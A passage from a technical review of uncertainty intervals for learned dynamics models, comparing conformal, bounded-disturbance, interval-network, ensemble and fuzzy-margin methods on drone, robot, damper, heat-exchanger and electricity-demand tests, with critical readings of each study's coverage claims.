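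No collisions occurred in ten trials of each simulated setting, probably because the controller accounts for the worst residual within the bound and most misses do no harm. But 60% coverage at each instant gives no guarantee for a whole flight. With a 40% miss rate per step, Boole's inequality gives no useful limit on the probability of at least one miss in three steps, and this controller takes 100 steps per second.

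Pan and colleagues also flew a 38-gram drone near two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s, with a target of 90%. Over five trials, the drone was too close to an obstacle 0.4% to 1.4% of the time, depending on how they trained the network. With two adaptive controllers that used simpler models of the wind, it was too close 53% of the time. The improvement is large, but the stated guarantee did not make the flights completely safe. The bound in these flights was also only approximate, because it relied on accelerations estimated from noisy measurements.

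### Unfamiliar conditions

Adaptive methods correct an interval only after errors appear, but a robot that drives onto ice needs a wider interval before it slips. In *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, Marques and Berenson (2026) use camera images to recognise such conditions in advance.

Their method compresses the image of the ground ahead into a few numbers and combines them with the robot's velocity and planned action. A decision tree then divides the calibration data into groups with similar prediction errors, and each group gets its own conformal correction. The robot can enter a new map without new calibration data if it has met similar ground elsewhere. Formally, the calibration data must be exchangeable with what the robot meets later. For example, ice must be equally slippery on every map, and the calibration data must include ice.

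Marques and Berenson tested the method on four simulated maps with normal and slippery ground. The robot's model was correct for normal ground only. Nominal coverage was 90%:

| Method | Coverage on normal ground | Coverage on slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 6.4% |
| One correction for all conditions | 100% | 62–72% |
| Correction by image, velocity and action | 90.5–91.2% | 91.0–93.8% |

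The single correction used data from the map under test, while the local one used only data from the other three. The single correction also made the regions on normal ground 40 to 53 times as large as necessary. Without images, the local correction made them about 60 times as large as necessary, so most of its benefit came from the images.

The local method also reached the goal without a collision in all 120 planning runs, while the single correction failed in every run. However, the guarantee covers only one step, and planning relied on an unproven extension to several steps. Marques and Berenson measured coverage on a regular grid of states and actions, so the coverage figures don't show how the planner's choices affect coverage. They also report that poor settings for the tree or the image network can lead to under-coverage.

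If the plant enters conditions unlike anything in its records, no group of past errors applies. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *PI3NN*, make the intervals widen there by default. Their method trains three networks. One predicts the output, and after a constant shift half of the training readings lie above it and half below. The other two, u(x) and l(x), learn the average distance of the readings above and below. The interval is

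[ f(x) − βl(x), f(x) + αu(x) ]

where f(x) is the shifted prediction. For 90% intervals, α and β are chosen so that about 5% of the training readings lie beyond each bound.

To widen the intervals on unfamiliar inputs, Liu and colleagues first train u and l as usual and record their average outputs. They then retrain from scratch, with the constant term of the last layer initially set to ten times that average. If u averages 0.6 °C, it now starts near 6 °C everywhere. Training lowers it where there are readings but tends to leave it high elsewhere.

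A confidence score measures how much the intervals widen at a new input. It is the average width on the training data divided by the width at the new input, capped at 1. In a test with ten input variables, the score averaged 0.91 on the training data and 0.28 on inputs shifted by two standard deviations. When the networks were trained from ordinary starting values, it fell only to 0.80 on the shifted inputs. In a test on US flight delays, networks trained on flights from the smallest airports had a score of 0.92 for other flights from such airports and 0.24 for flights from the largest ones, which have longer flights and taxi times.

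These results show that the method detects unfamiliar inputs, but Liu and colleagues report only interval widths for them, not coverage. The factor of ten sets the intervals' initial width, and nothing measured during training shows whether that is wide enough. In the ten-input test, the true output is a tenth of the sum of the cubed inputs, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a network had learned only the best linear approximation to this function, its predictions on the shifted inputs would be 8 too low on average. With a score of 0.28, its 90% intervals would be about 3.6 times their training width and extend about 7.4 either side of the prediction, so they would miss roughly half of the observations.

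Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are not guaranteed to widen everywhere, because the widening depends on how training arranges the network's linear pieces. The technique is more useful as an alarm. When the confidence score drops, a controller can slow the plant down or hand over to an operator, and neither response requires the interval to have the right coverage.

### Would a bound on the disturbance work better?

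A physical model with a limit on the disturbance can avoid all three problems. Suppose 90% of each temperature error carries into the next step and disturbances add at most 0.3 °C. The error can then never exceed 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3 °C. This bound holds over a trajectory of any length, with no need to divide a miss rate among the steps, and however the disturbances depend on each other. It also holds for any action the controller chooses, as long as the disturbance limit is valid for that action. Physical laws such as energy balances also hold at flows outside the recorded data.

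Conformal methods for control depend on similar limits. Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues need the factor L to predict several steps ahead, and the full guarantee of Pan and colleagues requires limits on how fast the dynamics and the trajectory change. In the drone flights, a controller that prepared for the largest estimated disturbance was too close to an obstacle 0.06% of the time, less than any version with a learned model.

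However, as with set-membership bounds, the guarantee fails if the limit is wrong. If disturbances in the example can reach 0.4 °C, the error can reach 4 °C. The cautious drone controller estimated its limit from recent data, so its bound was not guaranteed either. A physical model can also be wrong in new conditions. In Marques and Berenson's work, the equations for normal ground gave 6.4% coverage on slippery ground.

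A more cautious controller also needs more space. In the simulation with one obstacle and a changing disturbance, the worst-case controller kept an average of 1.59 m from the obstacle, compared with 0.36 m for the conformal controller, which learned during operation. But the conformal controller achieved this with an approximate bound. With the bound that Pan and colleagues derive without approximation, its average distance was 2.62 m, making it more cautious than the worst-case controller.

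The choice therefore depends on where the disturbance bound comes from. If it follows from something like a heater's maximum power, a bounded-disturbance method is the better basis for a hard safety limit. If the engineer must estimate the bound from data, calibration on whole runs with the controller switched on is easier to justify, because it assumes that future runs will resemble the recorded ones, which the engineer can keep checking as the plant operates.

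## How well assumption-free intervals are calibrated in engineering tests

Many engineers have neither a reliable bound on the disturbances nor enough separate runs for calibration, so they rely on the coverage that training alone achieves. In May 2026, Ferah and Kumbasar measured this coverage for their interval neural networks on four standard records and compared it with the coverage of three kinds of probabilistic network.

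### The May 2026 benchmark

The records come from a robot arm, a hair dryer (a laboratory device that blows heated air through a tube), a magnetorheological damper and a heat exchanger.

| Record | Readings | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 1,024 | 410 | 102 | 512 |
| Hair dryer | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Damper | 3,499 | 1,889 | 455 | 1,155 |
| Heat exchanger | 4,000 | 800 | 200 | 3,000 |

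All models ran in simulation mode, and each was trained ten times from different random seeds. The two-stage interval networks learn the point prediction first and the margins afterwards, while the one-stage networks learn both together. The probabilistic networks have hidden layers of the same sizes, but output a mean and a variance, which give Gaussian intervals. The Bayesian and dropout networks average 100 random passes per prediction, and each deep ensemble consists of five networks.

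The table gives the results at 90% nominal coverage, with absolute values for the margins of the interval networks. Each cell shows the mean coverage in percent, its standard deviation over the ten runs, and PINAW.

| Method | Robot arm | Hair dryer | Damper | Heat exchanger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval LSTM, two-stage | 89.8 ± 4.9; 0.423 | 90.3 ± 6.6; 0.143 | 89.8 ± 0.9; 0.126 | 89.5 ± 3.2; 0.237 |
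| Interval LSTM, one-stage | 91.0 ± 4.2; 0.431 | 92.1 ± 3.3; 0.129 | 89.3 ± 2.3; 0.119 | 90.6 ± 2.0; 0.213 |
| Bayesian LSTM | 87.3 ± 3.8; 0.404 | 90.2 ± 3.4; 0.149 | 90.2 ± 2.3; 0.114 | 88.3 ± 5.1; 0.231 |
| Dropout LSTM | 90.9 ± 3.2; 0.443 | 98.8 ± 1.0; 0.205 | 95.8 ± 1.4; 0.211 | 90.7 ± 1.3; 0.234 |
| LSTM ensemble | 96.0 ± 1.4; 0.551 | 92.9 ± 2.0; 0.120 | 91.3 ± 1.2; 0.099 | 91.0 ± 1.8; 0.221 |
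| Interval neural ODE, two-stage | 88.0 ± 2.1; 0.399 | 88.7 ± 2.5; 0.127 | 90.7 ± 1.2; 0.157 | 85.4 ± 2.7; 0.200 |
| Interval neural ODE, one-stage | 89.2 ± 1.8; 0.430 | 92.2 ± 4.1; 0.131 | 90.4 ± 2.4; 0.186 | 89.2 ± 3.8; 0.226 |
| Bayesian neural ODE | 92.5 ± 1.8; 0.465 | 92.6 ± 4.4; 0.176 | 94.6 ± 2.9; 0.327 | 93.1 ± 1.5; 0.297 |
| Dropout neural ODE | 96.2 ± 0.7; 0.495 | 98.5 ± 0.7; 0.160 | 93.5 ± 1.9; 0.183 | 93.1 ± 2.3; 0.240 |
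| Neural ODE ensemble | 94.1 ± 1.8; 0.437 | 91.8 ± 1.7; 0.122 | 94.6 ± 1.4; 0.162 | 92.7 ± 2.2; 0.249 |

Without assuming any error distribution, the interval LSTMs achieved mean coverage within about two percentage points of the 90% target on every record. The two-stage interval neural ODE fell furthest short, with 85.4% coverage on the heat exchanger. The dropout networks and ensembles had mean coverage above the target in all 16 cases.

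The pattern was similar at 95% nominal coverage. The interval LSTMs had mean coverage between 94.5% and 96.7%, while the two-stage neural ODE fell to 92.4% on the heat exchanger. The ensembles covered between 94.3% and 98.7%, and the dropout networks covered up to 99.7%.

### Does one-stage training calibrate better?

Ferah and Kumbasar recommend one-stage training for tighter, better-calibrated intervals. Readers can check the calibration claim in the next table, which shows how far mean coverage was from the target, in percentage points, averaged over the four records. The table includes the versions with ReLU margins.

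| Network | Two-stage, 90% | One-stage, 90% | Two-stage, 95% | One-stage, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, absolute value | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| LSTM, ReLU | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Neural ODE, absolute value | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Neural ODE, ReLU | 5.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

One-stage training clearly helped the neural ODE with ReLU margins. On the damper, for example, it raised mean coverage from 82.0% to 88.3%, a difference of about five standard errors. For the LSTM with absolute values, the two-stage mean was closer to 90% on all four records, but each difference was less than one standard error, so ten runs are too few to show which strategy is better there.

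Mean coverage also hides how far a single run can be from the target. A method whose runs cover 80% and 100% in equal numbers has a perfect mean, although every run is ten points off. The mean and standard deviation together give the typical (root-mean-square) distance of one run from 90%:

distance = √( (mean coverage − 90)² + (standard deviation)² )

| Method | Robot arm | Hair dryer | Damper | Heat exchanger |
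|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval LSTM, two-stage | 4.9 points | 6.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Interval LSTM, one-stage | 4.3 points | 3.9 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| LSTM ensemble | 6.2 points | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

By this measure, the one-stage LSTM is better than the two-stage LSTM on three of the four records. For the neural ODEs, one-stage training is better on the robot arm and heat exchanger and worse on the other two. One-stage training therefore has a slight advantage for an engineer who will use a single network, and a large advantage only where two-stage training works badly.

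The claim about tighter intervals holds for the LSTM but not for the neural ODE. One-stage training narrowed the LSTM's intervals on every record except the robot arm, but it widened the neural ODE's on all four. On the damper, the one-stage neural ODE's intervals were 18% wider at nearly the same coverage. On the heat exchanger, the extra width corrected a shortfall in coverage. If errors are normal, widening the two-stage intervals by 13% would also have brought them to 90% coverage, with a PINAW of 0.226, the same as for one-stage training. An engineer could make that correction with a calibration set, without retraining the network.

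### Interval networks against ensembles

In Ferah and Kumbasar's tests on the hair dryer and the damper, the LSTM ensemble had narrower intervals than either interval LSTM and covered more of the readings. Its intervals on the damper were 17% narrower than those of the one-stage LSTM. These results contradict their claim that deep ensembles and dropout are worse than their networks in both point predictions and intervals.

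On the other two records, the comparison depends on how one weighs coverage against width. The LSTM ensemble's intervals for the robot arm were the widest in the LSTM group and covered 96%. If every method's intervals were rescaled to cover exactly 90%, again assuming normal errors, the ensemble's intervals would be narrower than those of both interval networks in five of the eight combinations of network type and record. In the other three, they would be at most about 6% wider than the narrower of the two networks' intervals.

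Ferah and Kumbasar's preferred score, CWC, favours the ensembles even more:

| Method | Robot arm | Hair dryer | Damper | Heat exchanger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval LSTM, two-stage | 1.28 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Interval LSTM, one-stage | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| LSTM ensemble | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The neural ODE ensemble also had a lower CWC than both interval neural ODEs on every record. Part of this advantage arises because CWC penalises under-coverage steeply but over-coverage only through width. For example, the two-stage LSTM's mean coverage on the hair dryer was above 90%, and a run with exactly its mean coverage and width would have scored 0.14. Its average score was 0.53 because some runs fell well short of 90%, and CWC multiplies the width of a run with 80% coverage by 13. The ensembles seldom fell below 90%, so they mostly avoided this penalty.

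More accurate predictions explain another part, because smaller errors allow narrower intervals at the same coverage. On the damper, the LSTM ensemble's root-mean-square error was 17% lower than the two-stage LSTM's and 19% lower than the one-stage LSTM's. The dropout neural ODE also had lower errors than both interval neural ODEs on three of the four records, although Ferah and Kumbasar call dropout's point predictions consistently inferior.

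The comparison is not entirely fair to the interval networks, since an ensemble averages five networks and takes about five times as much computation to train. Averaging the bounds of five interval networks would probably reduce their variation between runs too, but the benchmark does not include this. Its results give no reason to prefer interval weights to an ensemble if an engineer can train five networks. However, the interval networks' coverage was usually closer to the target than the dropout networks' coverage.

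### Shortfalls, the width penalty and chance

In theory, the width penalty lowers the interval networks' coverage by 2λ, where λ is the penalty's weight in the loss. Ferah and Kumbasar do not report λ in either of their papers, so the observed shortfalls cannot be compared directly with this prediction.

With the same λ, the width penalty should lower coverage by the same number of points at the 90% and 95% nominal levels. For the two-stage neural ODE on the heat exchanger, coverage was 85.4% and 92.4%, which is 4.6 and 2.6 points too low. Intervals that are 10% too narrow at both levels fit these results better, since with normal errors they would cover 86.1% and 92.2%. This suggests that the network's errors were larger on new readings than on the 800 training readings. The width penalty may still have contributed, particularly if λ differed between the two levels.

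Chance is another possible explanation. If hits are independent, the standard error of a single network's coverage is 1.3 points on the robot-arm and hair-dryer tests, 0.9 on the damper and 0.5 on the heat exchanger. If hits have a correlation of 0.9 from one reading to the next, as in the earlier example, the standard error rises to 5.8 points on the robot-arm and hair-dryer tests, 3.8 on the damper and 2.4 on the heat exchanger. Averaging over ten seeds doesn't remove this error, because all ten networks were tested on the same readings.

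The two-stage neural ODE's shortfalls on the robot arm and the hair dryer, 2.1 and 1.3 points, could therefore easily be due to chance. Its shortfall on the heat exchanger is more than eight standard errors if hits are independent, but only about two if they are strongly correlated. But an unusually difficult test record would probably have lowered the other methods' coverage too, and the other three interval networks in the table covered between 89.2% and 90.6% of the same readings, so this shortfall more likely comes from the method than from the record.

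### One trained network and one set of choices

An engineer installs a single network, so the spread between runs matters as well as the average over ten. On the hair dryer, the two-stage interval LSTM's coverage had a mean of 90.3% and a standard deviation of 6.6 points between runs. If coverage varies roughly normally, about one in five such networks would cover less than 85% of the test readings. The validation set could help in choosing a better run, but it has only 100 readings. Even if each reading fell inside its interval independently of the others, coverage measured on 100 readings would have a standard error of three points, too large to distinguish reliably between networks that cover 85% and 90%.

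The design choices can matter even more than the seed. In their 2025 tests, Ferah and Kumbasar trained two-stage networks five times each on the damper, hair dryer and heat exchanger records, with the same proportions of training and test data. This allows a comparison of the same type of network, the two-stage neural ODE with absolute values, on the heat exchanger:

| Test | Root-mean-square error | Coverage at 90% | PINAW |
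|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, five runs | 0.586 | 92.9 ± 0.3% | 0.327 |
| 2026, ten runs | 0.591 | 85.4 ± 2.7% | 0.200 |

The point predictions in the 2025 and 2026 tests were almost equally accurate, but the 2026 intervals were 39% narrower and their coverage was 7.5 percentage points lower. The scaling of the data, the number of past inputs and the layer sizes changed between the tests, and λ may have changed too. Coverage varied by less than a percentage point across the five 2025 runs, but that spread reflected only the choice of seed, so it does not show how much coverage varies when these other settings change.

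The interval LSTM with ReLU margins was similarly inconsistent on the hair dryer. At a 90% target, its mean coverage was 78.7% in the 2025 test and 91.4% in the 2026 test. Using absolute values instead of ReLU for the margins raised coverage in the 2025 test to 90.6%.

### Margins trained for each horizon

The interval networks in these tests use the same margins at every step of a simulation, but Marín, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction interval methodology based on fuzzy numbers*, train separate margins for each prediction horizon. They start from an ordinary trained network and give each output-layer weight a lower and an upper margin, which makes it what they call an interval fuzzy number. With eight hidden units, this adds only 16 numbers to train for each horizon. The other weights remain fixed, so the method resembles a two-stage interval network with intervals only in the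 last layer.

The loss adds a coverage penalty to the width:

loss = 250 × PINAW + e^(−150 (PICP − c))

Because the loss adds the two terms, zero-width intervals score badly on it, which they do not on CWC. The penalty is mild near the target. A drop in coverage from 90% to 89% raises the loss by 3.5, as much as an increase of 0.014 in PINAW. Marín and colleagues minimise the loss with particle swarm optimisation.

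They first tested the method on 10,000 simulated readings from a nonlinear system whose noise depends on the previous output:

noise(k) = 0.5 e^(−y²(k − 1)) × (white noise)

The noise is strongest when the output is near zero, and about 2% as strong at an output of 2. The comparison method was a form of the delta method, with its width factor tuned on data to reach 90% coverage. The table shows coverage and PINAW for the neural network on the 2,000 test readings.

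| Steps ahead | Trained margins | Delta-type intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0%; 0.069 | 89.9%; 0.079 |
| 4 | 89.8%; 0.092 | 89.9%; 0.142 |
| 8 | 89.2%; 0.117 | 89.5%; 0.151 |
| 16 | 90.1%; 0.141 | 90.6%; 0.182 |

Both methods kept their coverage up to 16 steps ahead, but Marín and colleagues' intervals were 13% to 35% narrower than those of the delta-type method. Their width doubled between one step and 16 steps ahead, which allowed for the growing errors. The comparison is weaker evidence for trained bounds in general, because the delta-type method assumes constant noise and the simulated noise was far from constant. A mean-variance network would have been a stronger competitor because it can also adapt its interval width to the noise.

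Marín and colleagues then forecast electricity demand at 15-minute intervals, for an isolated village in Chile and for 20 homes in Loughborough, England. The Chilean data were split in time order, with 29 days at the end for testing. The Loughborough test set covered 19 summer days. These are the results for the neural network, again at 90% nominal coverage:

| Forecast horizon | Chilean village | Loughborough homes |
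|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88.0%; 0.157 | 89.9%; 0.364 |
| 1 hour | 88.2%; 0.179 | 92.1%; 0.441 |
| 1 day | 87.9%; 0.195 | 94.1%; 0.479 |
| 2 days | 87.6%; 0.204 | 94.2%; 0.512 |

Coverage was about two percentage points too low in Chile at every horizon. In Loughborough it was almost exact for the next reading but four points too high for the longer forecasts. This over-coverage probably arose because the test days were easier to predict than the training days, since coverage on the training data was close to the target. Marín and colleagues attribute it to the high variability of the Loughborough data, but margins trained on equally variable data would already allow for that variability, so it can't be the whole explanation.

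Chance could also explain much of the deviation. If hits were as strongly correlated as in the earlier example, the standard errors would be about 2.5 points in Chile and 3 points in Loughborough. Marín and colleagues repeated the search for the margins several times and kept the result with the lowest loss, but do not report how much coverage varied between repetitions. Still, a small neural network with trained margins stayed within about five points of its target in forecasts up to two days ahead.

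### Aircraft and changing conditions

The same methods are of interest for aircraft. In *Peaking into the Black-box*, van Beers and de Visser (2024) estimate prediction intervals for polynomial and neural-network models of the aerodynamics of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. For the neural networks, they validate two methods numerically, the bootstrap and the quality-driven loss. They add intervals because nobody can easily see how a black-box model turns its inputs into a prediction, which makes it hard to judge when the model is reliable.

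*Probabilistic prediction of estimated time of arrival* (2024) uses probabilistic networks, including Bayesian ones, to predict when flights will arrive. In situations unlike those in training, observed coverage showed that the networks greatly underestimated uncertainty, which the paper describes as unacceptable for air traffic management. These networks assume a distribution, so the result does not directly measure how trained bounds behave. But trained bounds can fail in the same way, because their loss is computed only from the training data.

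One possible remedy is to update the bounds during operation. *Neural network-based construction of online prediction intervals* (2020) trains networks to output the bounds directly and compares four ways of updating them as new measurements arrive, on two synthetic data sets and one real one. The most promising scheme uses a mechanism modelled on human memory and adapts to changes in the data, but like adaptive conformal prediction, it can respond to a change only after it has happened.

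### When the intervals were calibrated

These studies suggest several conditions for good calibration, but researchers have tested only some of them directly.

Ferah and Kumbasar tested which function to use for the margins. Averaged over the four records, absolute values did better than ReLU in all eight combinations of network type, training strategy and nominal level. Only this function changed within each comparison, so the results are fairly strong evidence that absolute values work better in their networks.

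Marín and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon, using separate margins for each one. Coverage stayed near 90% on the simulated system, and the errors on the demand records did not always grow with the horizon. A short horizon is therefore not essential if the margins are trained for the horizon in use. The claim that a short horizon matters for interval networks with a single set of margins is still an inference, because the benchmark reports only coverage averaged over the whole simulation.

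The claim that more training data help is also an inference. For the two-stage interval LSTM, the standard deviation between runs was 0.9 points with 1,889 training readings, 3.2 with 800, 4.9 with 410 and 6.6 with 400. The deviation falls as the number of readings rises, as expected, but the four systems also differ in many other ways, and the neural ODE's results do not follow the same order. A better test would train the same network on 400, 800 and 1,600 readings from the damper and use one fixed test set.

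The benefit of a small width penalty follows from the mathematics of the loss, but neither of Ferah and Kumbasar's papers shows how coverage changes with λ. There is better evidence that test conditions need to be similar to those in training, though the direct evidence comes from the probabilistic networks for flight arrivals. In the interval-network benchmark, the training and test readings for each system come from the same record, so good coverage there is only weak evidence about a damper that has aged or a heat exchanger with scale in its tubes. Training on one experiment and testing on another, recorded months later on the same machine, would measure how well coverage holds as the equipment changes, which engineers need to know.
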